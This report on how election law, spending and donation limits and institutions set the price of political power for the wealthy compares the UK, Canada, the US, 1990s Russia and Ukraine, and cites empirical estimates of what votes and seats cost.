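# How election law and political institutions set the price of power for the wealthy

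## What the conversion rate is and which systems are compared

The conversion rate of wealth into political power is how much political power a given sum of money buys under a given set of institutions. Its inverse, the price of power, is how much a buyer must spend to get a given amount of power. Election law affects the price by setting who may give money to politicians and how much a campaign may spend. The price also depends on courts, election regulators, the rules for passing a law, the ownership of television and newspapers, and the honesty of officials. This report compares five systems in which these institutions work very differently: the United Kingdom, Canada, the United States, Russia in the 1990s, and Ukraine.

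### What the money buys

"Political power" is too vague to serve as a unit because it covers quite different things that money can buy. The most familiar is votes, which in turn win offices. A donor pays for advertising and canvassers, and the candidate wins some votes she would otherwise have lost. The buyer cares about the marginal price, which is the cost of one more vote, seat or policy change, rather than the average cost. A candidate might spend an average of $20 per vote and still need several hundred dollars to win the next one, since most of her supporters would have voted for her anyway.

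Other buyers want a particular policy and care little who holds office. Two American law professors, Issacharoff and Karlan (1999), in *The Hydraulics of Campaign Finance Reform*, cite a press count of 109 members of the House of Representatives who had no opponent in 1998 but had raised an average of $392,225 each. Donors did not need to give money to help these candidates beat an opponent. Some of the money may have scared off challengers before the race began, but much of it looks like payment for goodwill. A Russian case shows more clearly what such goodwill can be worth. The economists Guriev and Rachinsky (2005), in *The Role of Oligarchs in Russian Capitalism*, describe how car makers lobbied for high tariffs on older imported cars. The tariffs gave them $2,000 to $4,000 of protection per car, at a time when Russian cars sold for $4,000 to $8,000.

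State capture is a still larger purchase, in which private actors use illicit or privileged payments to officials to shape laws and decrees to their advantage. In the mid-1990s the Russian government let bankers run auctions for controlling stakes in large resource companies, in exchange for loans that it never intended to repay. The bankers awarded the stakes to themselves at close to the reserve price. According to Guriev and Rachinsky, the government gave up this property to keep the bankers' support for Boris Yeltsin's re-election in 1996.

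These prices need not move together. A seat can be expensive to win in a country where a favorable tariff is cheap to obtain, so calling power cheap in a country means little without specifying which kind of power.

### Power from law and power from resources

A billionaire and a bus driver each have one vote, but the billionaire can also hire a lobbyist. *De Facto Political Power and Institutional Persistence* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2006) distinguishes *de jure* power, which constitutions and electoral systems allocate, from *de facto* power, which comes from the ability to organise, to lobby or bribe, or to use force. Political outcomes depend on the sum of the two, so a rich minority that loses *de jure* power can try to compensate by gaining more *de facto* power.

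Their main example is the American South. After the Civil War, slavery ended and the freed slaves gained the vote, but the landowning elite kept its wealth, education and capacity to act together. It blocked the distribution of land to the freed slaves and then took away their votes with literacy tests and poll taxes. The result was a low-wage, repressive economy much like the old one. As late as the 1940s, the region's output per head was only about half the national level.

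In a small model, the elite spends a total of *T* on politics and each dollar yields φ units of power, so the elite's power is φ*T*. The citizens' power is a random amount ω, which depends on how well they organise, plus a fixed bonus η if the country is a democracy. Whichever side has more power chooses the labour-market rules. If the elite wins, each of its members gains a rent *R* from low wages.

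Each member goes on spending until the last dollar adds exactly one dollar to the expected rent. Write *f* for the probability density of ω, which in the model falls as ω rises. The stopping point is then

- without democracy: φ · *f*(φ*T*) · *R* = 1
- with democracy: φ · *f*(φ*T* − η) · *R* = 1

Since φ and *R* are the same in both lines, the expressions inside *f* must be equal. The elite therefore spends η/φ more in a democracy than under a dictatorship and has the same chance of winning. If democracy gives the citizens 100 extra units of power and a dollar buys two units, the elite spends $50 more and keeps wages low as often as under a dictatorship.

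The parameter φ is a conversion rate, measured in units of power per dollar. In the model, raising η, for instance by widening the franchise, makes the elite spend more for the same odds of winning. Lowering φ means each dollar buys less power, so the elite stops spending at a lower level of power and loses more often. This is an argument for limiting how much power money can buy, as well as extending formal rights.

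Acemoglu and Robinson say that the exact offset is a special case, which requires that the elite already spends something under both regimes. The model also assumes that workers are too numerous to invest in power of their own, an assumption that trade unions and mass parties have at times disproved. *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2008), the fuller version, allows the offset to be partial. The South illustrates the mechanism but does not test it, because the elite there also used violence, which a price per dollar does not capture.

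In the model, the elite spends less under dictatorship and wins just as often. Low political spending is therefore weak evidence that power is expensive, because the wealthy may not need to spend.

### What a ceiling does to the price

Political money moves by several routes. A donation is money, goods or services given to a party or candidate. Campaign spending is what parties and candidates themselves spend to win votes. Independent spending pays for messages about an election without passing through any party's or candidate's accounts. Lobbying is trying to persuade legislators or officials directly, and much of it happens between elections.

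A donation limit caps what one donor may give to a party or candidate, and a spending limit caps what a candidate, party or outside group may spend on a campaign. In British and Canadian law, a third party is a person or group that campaigns without being a party or candidate. In American law, an independent expenditure is spending for or against a candidate that is not coordinated with any candidate or party.

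Up to a contribution limit, the donor pays the same price for influence as before, whereas a tax would raise the price of all influence. Beyond the limit, the donor has to spend any remaining money through another route, which has its own price.

Canada's legal limits are an example. The Government of Canada's *Canada Elections Act* (2000) lets an individual give a base amount of $1,500 a year to a party and the same again to that party's candidates and local associations. Both limits rise by $25 each January. Each was $1,750 in 2025, according to State and Federal Communications' *Elections Canada Publishes Federal Contribution Limits for 2025* (2025), so each is $1,775 in 2026. A third party has a base spending limit of $350,000 for the election period, according to the law firm Torys' guide *Advertising during the federal election* (2021). That limit rises to $630,000 for the year from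 April 2026 under the inflation factor of 1.800 published in the Canada Gazette (2026).

Suppose a Canadian with $1 million wants to help one party, and a dollar held by the party itself is worth one unit of influence, a dollar of third-party campaigning half a unit, and a dollar of lobbying or long-term persuasion a quarter. These rates are invented, but the example uses the real legal limits.

| Route | Ceiling (C$) | Units per dollar | Spent (C$) | Units bought |
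|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gifts to the party, its candidates and associations | 3,550 a year | 1 | 3,550 | 3,550 |
| Own campaign as a third party | 630,000 per general election | 0.5 | 630,000 | 315,000 |
| Lobbying, research institutes, media | None | 0.25 | 366,450 | 91,613 |
| Total | | | 1,000,000 | 410,163 |

The limits do not affect someone who gives $500. The millionaire pays $1 per unit of influence at first, then $2, then $4, and ends up with about 41% of what the money would have bought without limits. If Canada dropped the third-party ceiling but kept the donation limit, the same money would buy about 502,000 units. If third-party campaigning bought, for example, 0.9 units per dollar, nearly as much as a donation, the donation limit alone would reduce the millionaire's influence by only a tenth. The effect of a limit depends mostly on how much influence a dollar buys through the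 next-best route, which the limit's text does not specify.

Issacharoff and Karlan based the best-known case against donation limits on this displacement. They argue that political money, like water, has to go somewhere. When the law restricts funding for candidates, the money moves to the parties, and when it restricts the parties, the money moves to independent committees, then to advertisements about "issues", and finally to the owners of newspapers. They point to Wisconsin, where independent spending rose sharply after new donation limits took effect in 1994. In the state's 1998 Senate race, Russell Feingold voluntarily restricted his own campaign's money, and when he fell in the polls, the national Democratic Party and the Sierra Club, an environmental group, paid for a media blitz to support him.

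This is good evidence that limits redirect money, but weaker evidence that they fail to raise the price of influence. A donor who could have had more influence by running his own advertisements would presumably have been running them before the limit. Issacharoff and Karlan report that donors were reluctant to do so, because independent advertising can annoy the candidate it is supposed to help as well as the one it attacks. A dollar diverted by the limit therefore probably buys the donor less influence. Their stronger worry is that money leaving the parties may do everyone else more harm per dollar, even when it gives the donor less satisfaction, because a party has to balance many interests and a group with a single cause does not.

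A limit on donations also favors candidates rich enough to pay for their own campaigns if it isn't paired with a limit on spending. Their opponents can collect only small sums, so they must devote much of their time to fundraising. Canada removes most of this advantage by barring candidates from putting more than $5,000 of their own money into their campaigns.

### The five systems

The table lists the main national rules. In Russia and Ukraine, the most important ways the wealthy bought power were through state property and the media, which campaign donation limits do not cover, so those rows describe practice more than statute. Guriev and Rachinsky define an oligarch as a businessman with enough resources to influence national politics.

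| System and date | Who may give | Donation limit | Spending limit | Paid broadcast advertising | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom, September 2026 | Permissible donors, including individuals, companies and unions | None in force | Yes, for candidates and parties | No | Electoral Commission; police for candidates |
| Canada, 2026 | Individuals only | C$1,775 a year to a party, and the same to its candidates and associations | Yes, for candidates, parties and third parties | Yes | Commissioner of Canada Elections |
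| United States (federal), 2025–26 | Individuals and political committees; companies and unions only outside candidates' campaigns | $3,500 per candidate per election; $44,300 a year to a national party committee | None on candidates' own campaigns or on independent expenditure | Yes | Federal Election Commission |
| Russia, mid-1990s | In practice, oligarchs | No bearing on deals over state property | No bearing on deals over state property | Yes; oligarchs also held stakes in leading channels | Central Election Commission |
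| Ukraine, 1990s–2010s | In practice, oligarchs | No bearing on deals over state property | No bearing on deals over state property | Yes; oligarchs also owned leading channels | Central Election Commission |

A permissible donor is a person or body that the law allows to give political money. Britain has never limited how much a permissible donor can give. Ryan (2026), in the House of Commons Library briefing *How might a cap on donations affect political party income*, notes that candidates have faced spending limits since 1883 and parties since 2000, and that a bill now before Parliament would introduce the first donation limit, £100,000 a year for voters who live abroad. Canada lets only individuals give to parties and candidates, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *2025 federal election third party regulated activities*. The American figures come from a summary for donors, *New FEC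 Contribution Limits for 2026 Cycle*.

Britain and the United States limit political money in nearly opposite ways. A British donor can give a party any amount, but the party's election spending is capped and it can't buy television advertisements. In the United States, donors can give a candidate very little, but the candidate can spend everything she raises, and outsiders can also spend as much as they like. Counting each country's limits would make the two look about equally strict. Canada limits both donations and spending.

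### The order of the checks

The best starting point for judging a particular country is what a vote, a seat or a whole party costs there, because a rule can only raise or lower that price, and without a starting figure nobody can tell whether the change matters. Spending limits come next, since they cap what a campaign can spend, whatever the source of the money. Then come the rules on who may give and how much, which determine where money enters and where it goes when that route is closed. Courts can overturn either kind of limit, as they have in the United States, so the next step is to check which limits survive. Enforcement comes after that, because a regulator can't enforce a rule that a court has struck down.

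The factors so far concern elections, but a buyer who has won an election may still not get a law passed. The number of veto players, the people or bodies whose consent a change in the law requires, determines how many more he has to buy. Media ownership comes next, as a way of reaching voters that campaign rules mostly don't restrict. Whether officials sell state decisions directly comes late in the order, although it can outweigh everything before it. Where a businessman can pay a minister for a decree, the donation limit hardly matters. An observer who already has strong evidence of such payments should start with them.

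The last check applies the same questions to AI-held wealth, meaning money that an AI system owns or in practice directs towards its own ends. It has to come last because whether a rule would still bind a buyer who is not a person depends on what the rule restricts: who may give, the size of a gift, or the total that anyone may spend.

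## Estimating what a vote, a seat and a party cost

The price of a vote is the extra money a campaign spends divided by the extra votes that money wins. The same division gives the price of a seat or a meeting with a minister, so an observer first decides which of the three the buyer wants. She then looks for evidence of how much a little more spending would add. Estimates for the same country can easily differ by a factor of two, so the answer should be a range.

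Britain has the longest records of candidates' spending, which they have had to declare since 1854. Cagé and Dewitte (2025), in *It Takes Money to Make MPs*, used the returns from 1857 to 2017 to compare the same candidates across elections in which they spent different amounts. When a candidate's share of the spending in her constituency rises by one percentage point, her votes rise by about 1.1%. In an earlier article, they estimated that the extra point costs €905 on average and goes with 119 more votes, or about €7.60 per vote. They don't claim that the spending causes all of the gain. A candidate who becomes more popular between two elections may attract both more money and more votes.

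The simplest formula for a seat is

cost of a seat = votes needed × marginal price of a vote

This works for small gaps, but it understates the cost of large ones, since the tenth leaflet through a door does less than the first. One way to allow for diminishing returns is to assume that each doubling of a campaign's spending wins the same number of votes. If the campaign already spends *S*, a doubling wins *D* votes, and the candidate needs *N* more, then

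cost of a seat = *S* × (2^(*N*/*D*) − 1)

If a candidate has spent £10,000 and each doubling of her spending wins 1,000 votes, the first extra thousand votes cost her £10,000, the second £20,000 and the third £40,000. The number of votes a doubling wins, *D*, is 0.69 × *S*/*p*, where *S* is her current spending and *p* is the marginal price of a vote at that level.

The number of votes a candidate needs to gain depends on where they come from. A candidate who is 2,000 votes behind can catch up by turning out about 2,000 people who would have stayed at home, or by persuading about 1,000 of her rival's voters to switch, because each switch adds a vote to her total and takes one from his.

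### Prices in Britain and France

Bekkouche, Cagé and Dewitte (2020) provide the most detailed estimates in *The Heterogeneous Price of a Vote*. They collected data on candidates' spending and votes in French legislative elections from 1993 to 2017 and British general elections from 1997 to 2017.

Bekkouche and colleagues' best evidence that money wins votes comes from a French reform. In 1995 France banned companies and other legal entities from giving to candidates. President Jacques Chirac then called an election for 1997, a year early, and candidates who had relied on company money had little time to replace it. For each euro that a candidate had received from companies and similar donors in 1993, her total revenue fell by about 60 cents. Many other candidates, some of them in the same parties, had taken no such money and so lost nothing. Among the 1,517 candidates who ran both times,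 losing one percentage point of the share of local spending reduced a candidate's votes, measured relative to abstentions, by 0.5% to 0.9%. Bekkouche and colleagues found no sign that these candidates' parties had already been losing ground in the same districts before the ban.

Each party's price per vote is the extra spending divided by the estimated number of extra votes the party would win nationwide if all its candidates spent somewhat more. The table gives the lowest and highest price for each party over the period, leaving out France's unusual 2017 election.

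| Party | Price of one more vote (2017 euros) |
|---|---|
| UK: Conservatives | 3.9–5.2 |
| UK: Labour | 6.5–7.9 |
| UK: Liberal Democrats | 2.0–7.3 |
| UK: UK Independence Party (UKIP) | 4.7–52.5 |
| France: main right-wing party | 7–11 |
| France: Greens | 9–19 |
| France: Socialists | 13–21 |
| France: Communists | 24–59 |
| France: National Front | 29–93 |

The British prices are weaker evidence than the French ones because Britain had no comparable reform, so the estimates rely on statistical controls. In both countries, though, votes for parties far from the center usually cost several times as much as votes for mainstream parties. Bekkouche and colleagues suggest that many voters feel a stigma about supporting the far right, and they find that far-right spending works better in districts where the far right already had more support. They also consider other explanations, such as weaker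 candidates and policies so well known that advertising adds little. The price of a UKIP vote fell from €52.5 in 1997 to €4.7 in 2015, then rose to €18 in 2017. So a wealthy backer of a fringe party pays a lot per vote at first, but the price can fall sharply within a few elections.

All these prices are averages over every seat, including seats that no amount of money would flip. Cagé and Dewitte report that the link between spending and votes has strengthened most in marginal constituencies since the 1960s. A buyer who can choose where to spend may therefore pay less than the average.

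### Why American studies find so little

For a long time, the best evidence from the United States seemed to contradict all this. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman 2018) pooled 49 field experiments in which campaigns contacted some voters and not others, mostly at random. On average, contact had no detectable effect on whom people voted for in general elections. If that were true of all campaigning, the price of persuading an American voter would be close to infinite.

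The results differ partly because the studies measure different things. Kalla and Broockman looked at persuasion, while the European estimates include all the ways money helps a candidate, such as by bringing supporters out to vote. But this can't explain the whole difference, because the European data contain signs of persuasion too. In Britain, spending by the Conservatives or the Liberal Democrats reduces the votes of their main rivals, which wouldn't happen if it only mobilized their own supporters.

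Bekkouche and colleagues think the main reason is saturation. One more advertisement will do very little where voters have already seen hundreds. They calculate that House incumbents and their challengers spent an average of about $1.09 million each in 2016, 16 to 20 times as much per voter as candidates in Britain. The true gap is probably wider, because they assume 710,000 registered voters per district. Across 435 districts, that would be 309 million voters, about the entire American population at the 2010 census.

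Later work fits this account fairly well. In *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections*, Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw (2022) studied races from 2000 to 2018 and found that television advertising moves votes, mainly by persuasion. The effects were much larger in races for lower offices than in presidential ones. Voters know less about a candidate for state treasurer than about a candidate for president, so they can learn more from an advertisement. American votes therefore cost most in races where the candidates are famous and money is already plentiful.

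### Spending per registered voter

Total campaign spending roughly indicates how saturated a country is, but the totals are hard to compare because countries count different things over different periods.

Mason (2025), in *Election Labour spent 30% more than Tories in campaign*, uses Electoral Commission data to report that UK parties spent a record total of more than £94 million on the 2024 election, including £30 million by Labour and £23 million by the Conservatives. That would leave an implausible £41 million for the smaller parties, so the total may already include the £23 million that Transparency International UK says candidates spent. If it doesn't, parties and candidates together spent about £117 million. With roughly 48 million registered voters, spending was between £1.95 and £2.45 per voter.

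The Federal Election Commission's *Statistical Summary of 24-Month Campaign Activity of the 2023-2024 Election Cycle* (2025) reports that in the United States presidential candidates spent $1.8 billion, congressional candidates $3.7 billion, parties $2.6 billion and political action committees $15.5 billion, and that independent expenditure came to $4.4 billion. Adding all five would count many dollars more than once, because political action committees give to candidates and also pay for most of the independent expenditure. Candidates' spending plus independent expenditure comes to $9.9 billion. Adding the parties' other spending brings the total to $12.4 billion, with some double counting. The country has about 174 million registered voters according to the Census Bureau's survey, or 211 million according to state rolls.

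Canada's figure for 2025 is a minimum because it covers only the two main parties' spending on Meta's platforms during the campaign. The Hill Times' *Tories and Grits close in second-quarter fundraising as donations drop off* puts that spending at C$4.7 million for the Liberals and C$3.38 million for the Conservatives, with full party expenses due in early 2026. Canada had about 28.7 million registered voters.

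| Election | Spending counted | Per registered voter | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, 2024 | £94–117 million | £1.95–2.45 | Staff, offices, party conferences |
| Canada, 2025 | C$8.1 million (two parties' Meta advertising only) | C$0.28, a floor | All other campaign spending; everything before the campaign |
| US, 2024 | $9.9–12.4 billion | $47–71 | State and local races; advocacy that groups need not report |

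Campaign spending totals leave out large costs. Staff and offices, which aren't counted, make up about half of what the biggest British parties spend, according to Transparency International UK. Annual conferences aren't counted either, according to the Institute for Government's *How is election spending regulated in the UK?* In Canada, the Conservatives spent just under C$50 million in 2024, before the campaign began, as iNFOnews' *The Conservative party raised a record amount in 2024* reports. That is about C$1.74 per registered voter that a total for the campaign period would leave out.

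At 2024 exchange rates, Americans spent roughly 15 to 30 times as much on elections per registered voter as the British. But the American figure covers two years, primaries and three kinds of federal office, while the British figure covers one year of spending by parties and only a few weeks by candidates. Spending by House candidates alone, $2.2 billion or $10 to $13 per registered voter, is more comparable to British spending on House of Commons elections, and is still several times higher per voter.

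### Closing a gap of 2,000 votes

Suppose a British candidate from a major party expects to lose by 2,000 votes in a constituency with 74,000 registered voters, about the average. Her spending starts at £10,500, roughly the average for Labour's candidates in 2024, who spent £6.6 million in total. The prices above suggest a low estimate of €4 per vote and a high one of €8, or about £4.50 and £9 after conversion into pounds and adjustment for inflation.

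By the simple formula, 2,000 votes cost £9,000 to £18,000. With diminishing returns, they cost £14,200 to £47,800. In that version, doubling her spending wins about 1,620 votes, or 2.2% of the electorate, at £4.50 a vote, and half as many at £9.

The American example is a House incumbent in a close race who is behind by the same number of votes. Issue One, a campaign group, found that the typical House member seeking re-election in a toss-up race in 2024 raised about $10,900 a day, or roughly $8 million over two years. No American estimate of the marginal price of a vote at that level of spending is as good as the European ones, so this example uses the British estimate that doubling spending wins 1.1% to 2.2% of the electorate. In a district with 400,000 registered voters, that is 4,400 to 8,700 votes.

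| | UK, low | UK, high | US House, low | US House, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current spending | £10,500 | £10,500 | $8 million | $8 million |
| Votes won by doubling it | 1,620 | 810 | 8,700 | 4,400 |
| Cost of 2,000 votes from people who would not have voted | £14,200 | £47,800 | $1.4 million | $3.0 million |
| Cost of 1,000 votes from the rival | £5,600 | £14,200 | $0.7 million | $1.4 million |

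The American figures are much less certain than the British ones because they depend on a pattern from Britain still holding when a campaign spends about a hundred times as much per voter. If further advertising in such a race persuades almost nobody, as Kalla and Broockman's results suggest, even the high estimate is too low. But a challenger who starts with $2 million pays only a quarter as much for the same votes. By this formula, the price rises in proportion to what a campaign already spends, so votes cost a donor least when the candidate is underfunded.

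In Britain, the legal spending limit matters more than the price of a vote. The Electoral Commission's *General election candidate spending and donation data published* (2025) gives the 2024 ceiling for a candidate as £11,390 plus 8p or 12p per registered voter, depending on the type of constituency. For 74,000 voters that is £17,300 or £20,300, which leaves the candidate at most £9,800 to add to her spending. Spending up to the ceiling would win her between 580 and 1,530 more votes. If it won her 1,530, she could close the gap only if at least three in ten of them came from her rival, and if it won her 580, she couldn't close it at all. A rich backer can't make up the difference by spending more on her campaign, as he could in the United States, but he can give to the national party and hope that its campaign helps her.

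The calculation also assumes that her opponents don't respond to her spending. In the French data, Bekkouche and colleagues found that when an incumbent spent more, challengers spent more too, and more of them ran. If a rival matches part of her extra spending, the seat costs more than the formula predicts.

### What a party costs

Suppose that a British party is 30 seats short of a majority and needs 2,000 extra votes in each. At the prices above, winning these seats would cost £430,000 to £1.4 million in total, if the law allowed its candidates to spend that much. That is far less than the £30 million that Labour spent nationally, but the estimate assumes that the party already has a national campaign, a known leader and millions of loyal voters. A buyer without them would also have to pay for those, and UKIP's early prices suggest how expensive that is.

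Becoming an existing party's most important donor is far cheaper, above all when the party is doing badly. The Conservatives declared over £19 million in donations during the 2019 campaign but under £1.9 million during the 2024 one, according to the BBC's *Labour got more donations than other parties combined*. A £2 million gift would have increased their campaign donations by about a tenth in 2019 and more than doubled them in 2024. Becoming one of the main backers of a smaller, newer party costs even less. Reform UK's second-biggest donor during the 2024 campaign, the businessman Zia Yusuf, gave £200,000. He became the party's chairman after the election, though that doesn't prove that the money got him the job.

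### Where the estimates go wrong

The collapse in Conservative donations also shows why the raw link between money and votes is misleading. Labour received more than £9.5 million in the same campaign, and Fisher's *Party finance* links the growth in Labour's income to the party's growing popularity. Because donors like to back winners, simply comparing the parties' money with their results would credit the donations with votes that Labour was going to win anyway.

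The size of this error is partly known. In the raw British data, a candidate with one more percentage point of local spending has 3.1% more votes relative to abstentions. When Bekkouche and colleagues compare each candidate only with the same candidate at other elections, the figure drops to 1.4%. Most of the raw link therefore reflects who the candidates are, and failing to account for this makes votes look less than half as expensive as they are. The opposite bias is also possible, because a candidate who fears losing her seat may spend heavily, which makes money look less effective than it is.

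Mistaking the average cost of a seat for the marginal cost is even more misleading. In 2024 Labour spent £30 million and won 411 seats, or about £73,000 per seat, while the Conservatives spent £23 million and won 121, or about £190,000 per seat. But Miori and Green, in *The Most Disproportionate UK Election*, show that Labour doubled its number of seats while gaining only 1.6 percentage points of the vote. Anti-Conservative voters backed whichever of Labour and the Liberal Democrats was better placed locally, and Reform UK took votes from the Conservatives. Labour's money bought neither advantage, so another £73,000 would not have bought it another seat.

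A buyer may not need to elect anyone. Cagé and Dewitte recount a case from 2021, when British newspapers reported that a major Conservative donor had paid £100,000 for a breakfast with Boris Johnson, then prime minister. That is a third of one percent of what Labour spent on winning the 2024 election. Even at the high estimate, it is also more than enough to close a 2,000-vote gap in one constituency, but most donors would gain much less from one backbench MP than from an hour with the head of the government. The £100,000 pays only for access. The price of a decision also depends on how often such meetings change a politician's mind, which is much harder to measure than votes.

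## Limits on what campaigns may spend

The British candidate who was 2,000 votes behind could probably have afforded the votes she needed, but the law let her spend only £9,800 more. A spending limit affects every campaign this way, whether its money comes from one billionaire or ten thousand party members. Judging a country's limits means checking how high they are, what period they cover, and what campaign spending they miss.

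### The British limits

Parliament first limited candidates' spending in 1883, after a corrupt and expensive general election in 1880. The limit was a lump sum plus an amount for each thousand voters, and it was roughly twice as high in the mostly rural counties as in the mostly urban boroughs. In a constituency of 10,000 voters, a candidate could spend £620 in a borough and £1,190 in a county, according to the formulas in the appendix to *How Do Campaign Spending Limits Affect Elections?* (Fouirnaies 2021). Parliament has changed the amounts many times but kept this structure. The limit is still higher in counties, at 12p per voter compared with 8p in boroughs, but the difference is much smaller.

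This limit applies from the day Parliament dissolves or the candidate is nominated, whichever is later, until polling day. According to Cagé and Dewitte, this period usually lasts three to six weeks.

Parties had no national limit on spending until the Political Parties, Elections and Referendums Act 2000, which allowed them £30,000 for each constituency they contested. The limit covers the 365 days before a general election. Because the prime minister chooses the date, parties often don't know the year has started until most of it is over.

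In 2023 the government raised the party limit to £54,010 per constituency and the candidates' limits by about a third, to make up for inflation. A party that contests all 632 seats outside Northern Ireland can now spend £34.1 million, up from £19 million. Labour and the Conservatives both spent more in 2024 than the old limit allowed.

### The Canadian limits

Canada limits spending by candidates, parties and third parties, and adjusts the limits for inflation every April. Under the Canada Elections Act, a party's base limit is 73.5 cents for each registered voter in the districts where it has a candidate. For the year from April 2026, the inflation adjustment raises this to C$1.32 per voter, or about C$38 million for a party with a candidate in every district.

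A candidate's base spending limit is C$2.1735 for each of the first 15,000 voters in the district, C$1.092 for each of the next 10,000, and C$0.546 for each voter after that. In a district of 84,000 voters, about the average, the limit comes to C$136,000 after adjustment for inflation. A third party can spend C$630,000 in total, but no more than C$5,400 of that on promoting or opposing candidates in any one district.

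These limits cover only the election period, which lasts 37 to 51 days. If the election is held on its scheduled date in October, further limits apply from 30 June until the campaign begins. At current rates, a party could spend up to C$2.52 million on advertising in that period, and a third party up to C$1.26 million on its campaigning. The further limits do not apply before an early election, such as those of 2021 and 2025.

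| | United Kingdom | Canada |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate in an average constituency | £17,300–20,300 | C$136,000 |
| Party contesting every seat | £34.1 million | C$38 million |
| Period for candidates | 3–6 weeks | 37–51 days |
| Period for parties | 365 days | 37–51 days, plus the summer before a scheduled election |
| Party and all its candidates, per registered voter | £0.96 | C$2.95 |

The Canadian total is worth about £1.60 per voter, two-thirds more than the British total, and a party can spend it all in a few weeks. Over half of the Canadian total belongs to individual candidates, who can spend it only in their own districts. In Britain, about three-quarters belongs to the national party, which can direct much of it to the seats it most wants to win.

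### What happened in Britain when the limits moved

A spending limit has no effect if it is higher than anyone wants to spend. To find out whether British limits have had an effect, Fouirnaies collected the spending returns of more than 70,000 candidates for the House of Commons from 1885 to 2019.

The limit depends on the number of voters and on whether the constituency is a county or a borough. Either could affect the contest directly, so he couldn't just compare constituencies with high and low limits. He used reforms that changed the limit by different amounts in counties and boroughs. In 1918 Parliament cut the average county limit by about £107,000 in modern prices and the average borough limit by £25,000. In 1950 it cut them by about £27,000 and £18,000. If limits matter, these reforms should have changed elections more in counties than in boroughs.

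An earlier version of the study, Fouirnaies (2016), *How Do Campaign Spending Limits Affect Electoral Competition?*, sets out the calculation. In words, it is

outcome = β × limit + constituency effect + (constituency trend × voters) + election effect + (election trend × voters) + error

The constituency terms control for each constituency's permanent features and for growth in its electorate. The election terms control for changes across the whole country in a given year, such as women voting for the first time in 1918. The only remaining differences in the spending limit are those the reforms created between counties and boroughs, and β is their effect.

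The method would give misleading results if something else had changed rural elections at the same time. MPs defended the cuts in county limits by saying that transport had improved, and better transport could have affected rural campaigns in other ways. But the results still hold when Fouirnaies allows for separate trends in counties and boroughs. Liberal, Conservative and Labour politicians each introduced one of the main reforms, which makes it less likely that one party designed them all for its own benefit.

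According to the appendix, raising the limit by £10,000 increases the average candidate's spending by about £5,300, mainly on advertising. One fewer candidate stands for every 20 constituencies, and incumbents gain about 0.7 percentage points of the vote. Labour does worst from higher limits. Its candidates spend only about £1,800 of each extra £10,000 allowed, compared with about £5,800 for Conservative candidates, and its share of the vote falls by about one percentage point.

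These effects are small at today's limits. The 2023 increase let candidates in an average constituency spend another £4,200 to £4,900, which on these estimates is worth about a third of a percentage point to an incumbent.

Fouirnaies's results depend heavily on the 1918 cut in spending limits, which had been far above today's. When he excludes the elections before 1918, the estimated increase in average spending from a £10,000 higher limit falls from £5,300 to £1,100, and the gain to incumbents becomes too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The effect on the number of candidates remains, but it disappears when he also excludes the elections of the early 1920s. The study is therefore good evidence that very high limits reduce competition, but much weaker evidence about the effects of small changes to a low limit.

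### Brazil's mayors

Brazil provides a cleaner test of spending limits. In 2015, during a major corruption scandal involving the state oil company Petrobras, its congress limited spending on mayoral campaigns. A candidate could spend R$100,000 (about $30,000) or 70% of the most any candidate had spent in that municipality in 2012, whichever was higher. The R$100,000 limit therefore applied where the 2012 maximum was R$142,857 or less, and the 70% limit applied elsewhere.

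The adjustment for inflation created a gap at this threshold. The flat limit rose by 8%, because it was set in 2015 prices, while the 70% limit rose by 33.7%, because it was based on 2012 prices. Municipalities just below the threshold ended up with a limit of about R$108,000, and those just above it with about R$134,000, roughly 25% more. Avis, Ferraz and colleagues (2017), in *Money and Politics*, compared the two groups in the 2016 elections. Before the reform, the groups had been very similar in income, literacy and the number of candidates. Brazil's supreme court also banned company donations in 2015, but the ban applied on both sides of the threshold, so it can't explain a difference between them.

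Avis and colleagues estimate that a 25% lower spending limit attracted 9% more candidates, and that the average candidate was 40% less wealthy. Re-election rates were 11 percentage points lower. The winners were also less wealthy and put less of their own money into their campaigns.

They explain these results with a contest model. Each candidate *i* spends *x*ᵢ, and *a*ᵢ measures how well her spending works, so her chance of winning is

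*a*ᵢ*x*ᵢ / (sum of *a*ⱼ*x*ⱼ over all candidates)

Raising money costs a candidate *c*ᵢ per unit, which is low if she is rich or well connected. If winning is worth 1, she runs only when *a*ᵢ/*c*ᵢ exceeds the total in the denominator. A higher ceiling lets the best-funded candidates spend more, which raises that total and drives out those who find money hardest to raise.

Suppose that winning is worth £90,000 to each of three candidates whose spending is equally effective. Raising £1 costs the first candidate £1, the second £2 and the third £3.20, counting time and effort as well as money. The table shows the model's predictions for these invented numbers.

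| Cost of raising £1 | Spending without a limit | Chance of winning | Spending with a £9,000 limit | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £1.00 | £20,000 | 67% | £9,000 | 40% |
| £2.00 | £10,000 | 33% | £9,000 | 40% |
| £3.20 | Doesn't run | 0% | £4,500 | 20% |

The third candidate enters because the limit reduces how much her rivals can spend. In the published version of the model, candidates can also spend money informally, outside the limit, but this is less effective. When the richest candidate reaches the £9,000 limit, another £1 of ordinary campaigning would be worth £2.40 to her. She will therefore evade the limit only if informal spending is at least 42% as effective as ordinary spending, since otherwise each £1 would bring her less than it costs.

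In the published article, Avis, Ferraz and colleagues (2022) found that stricter limits changed who held power but led to no significant short-run improvement in policy outcomes such as education and health. But these outcomes only indirectly measure what wealthy backers get. A contractor who pays for a mayor's campaign wants contracts, and he could lose them without any change in test scores.

### Cheaper campaigns and a stronger link to votes

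British candidates now spend very little by historical standards. Cagé and Dewitte calculate that the average candidate in the 1860s and 1870s spent 27 times a household's annual earnings. In the most recent elections they studied, the figure was 0.18, or about two months' earnings. Yet the link between spending and votes grew stronger. It peaked in 1997, when an extra percentage point of the total spending in a constituency was associated with a gain in votes almost ten times as large as in 1886. It weakened suddenly in 2001 but stayed fairly strong by historical standards.

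Cagé and Dewitte measure the link between spending and votes per percentage point of local spending, and a point has become much cheaper. A stronger link therefore doesn't show that limits have failed or that money now matters more than ever. One percentage point costs about £5,000 if all the candidates in a constituency spend £500,000 between them, but only about £250 if they spend £25,000. When campaigns are small, a modest sum buys a large share of the campaigning, so a pound can win more votes than it used to. A wealthy backer still gains little from this if the ceiling stops him after the first few thousand pounds.

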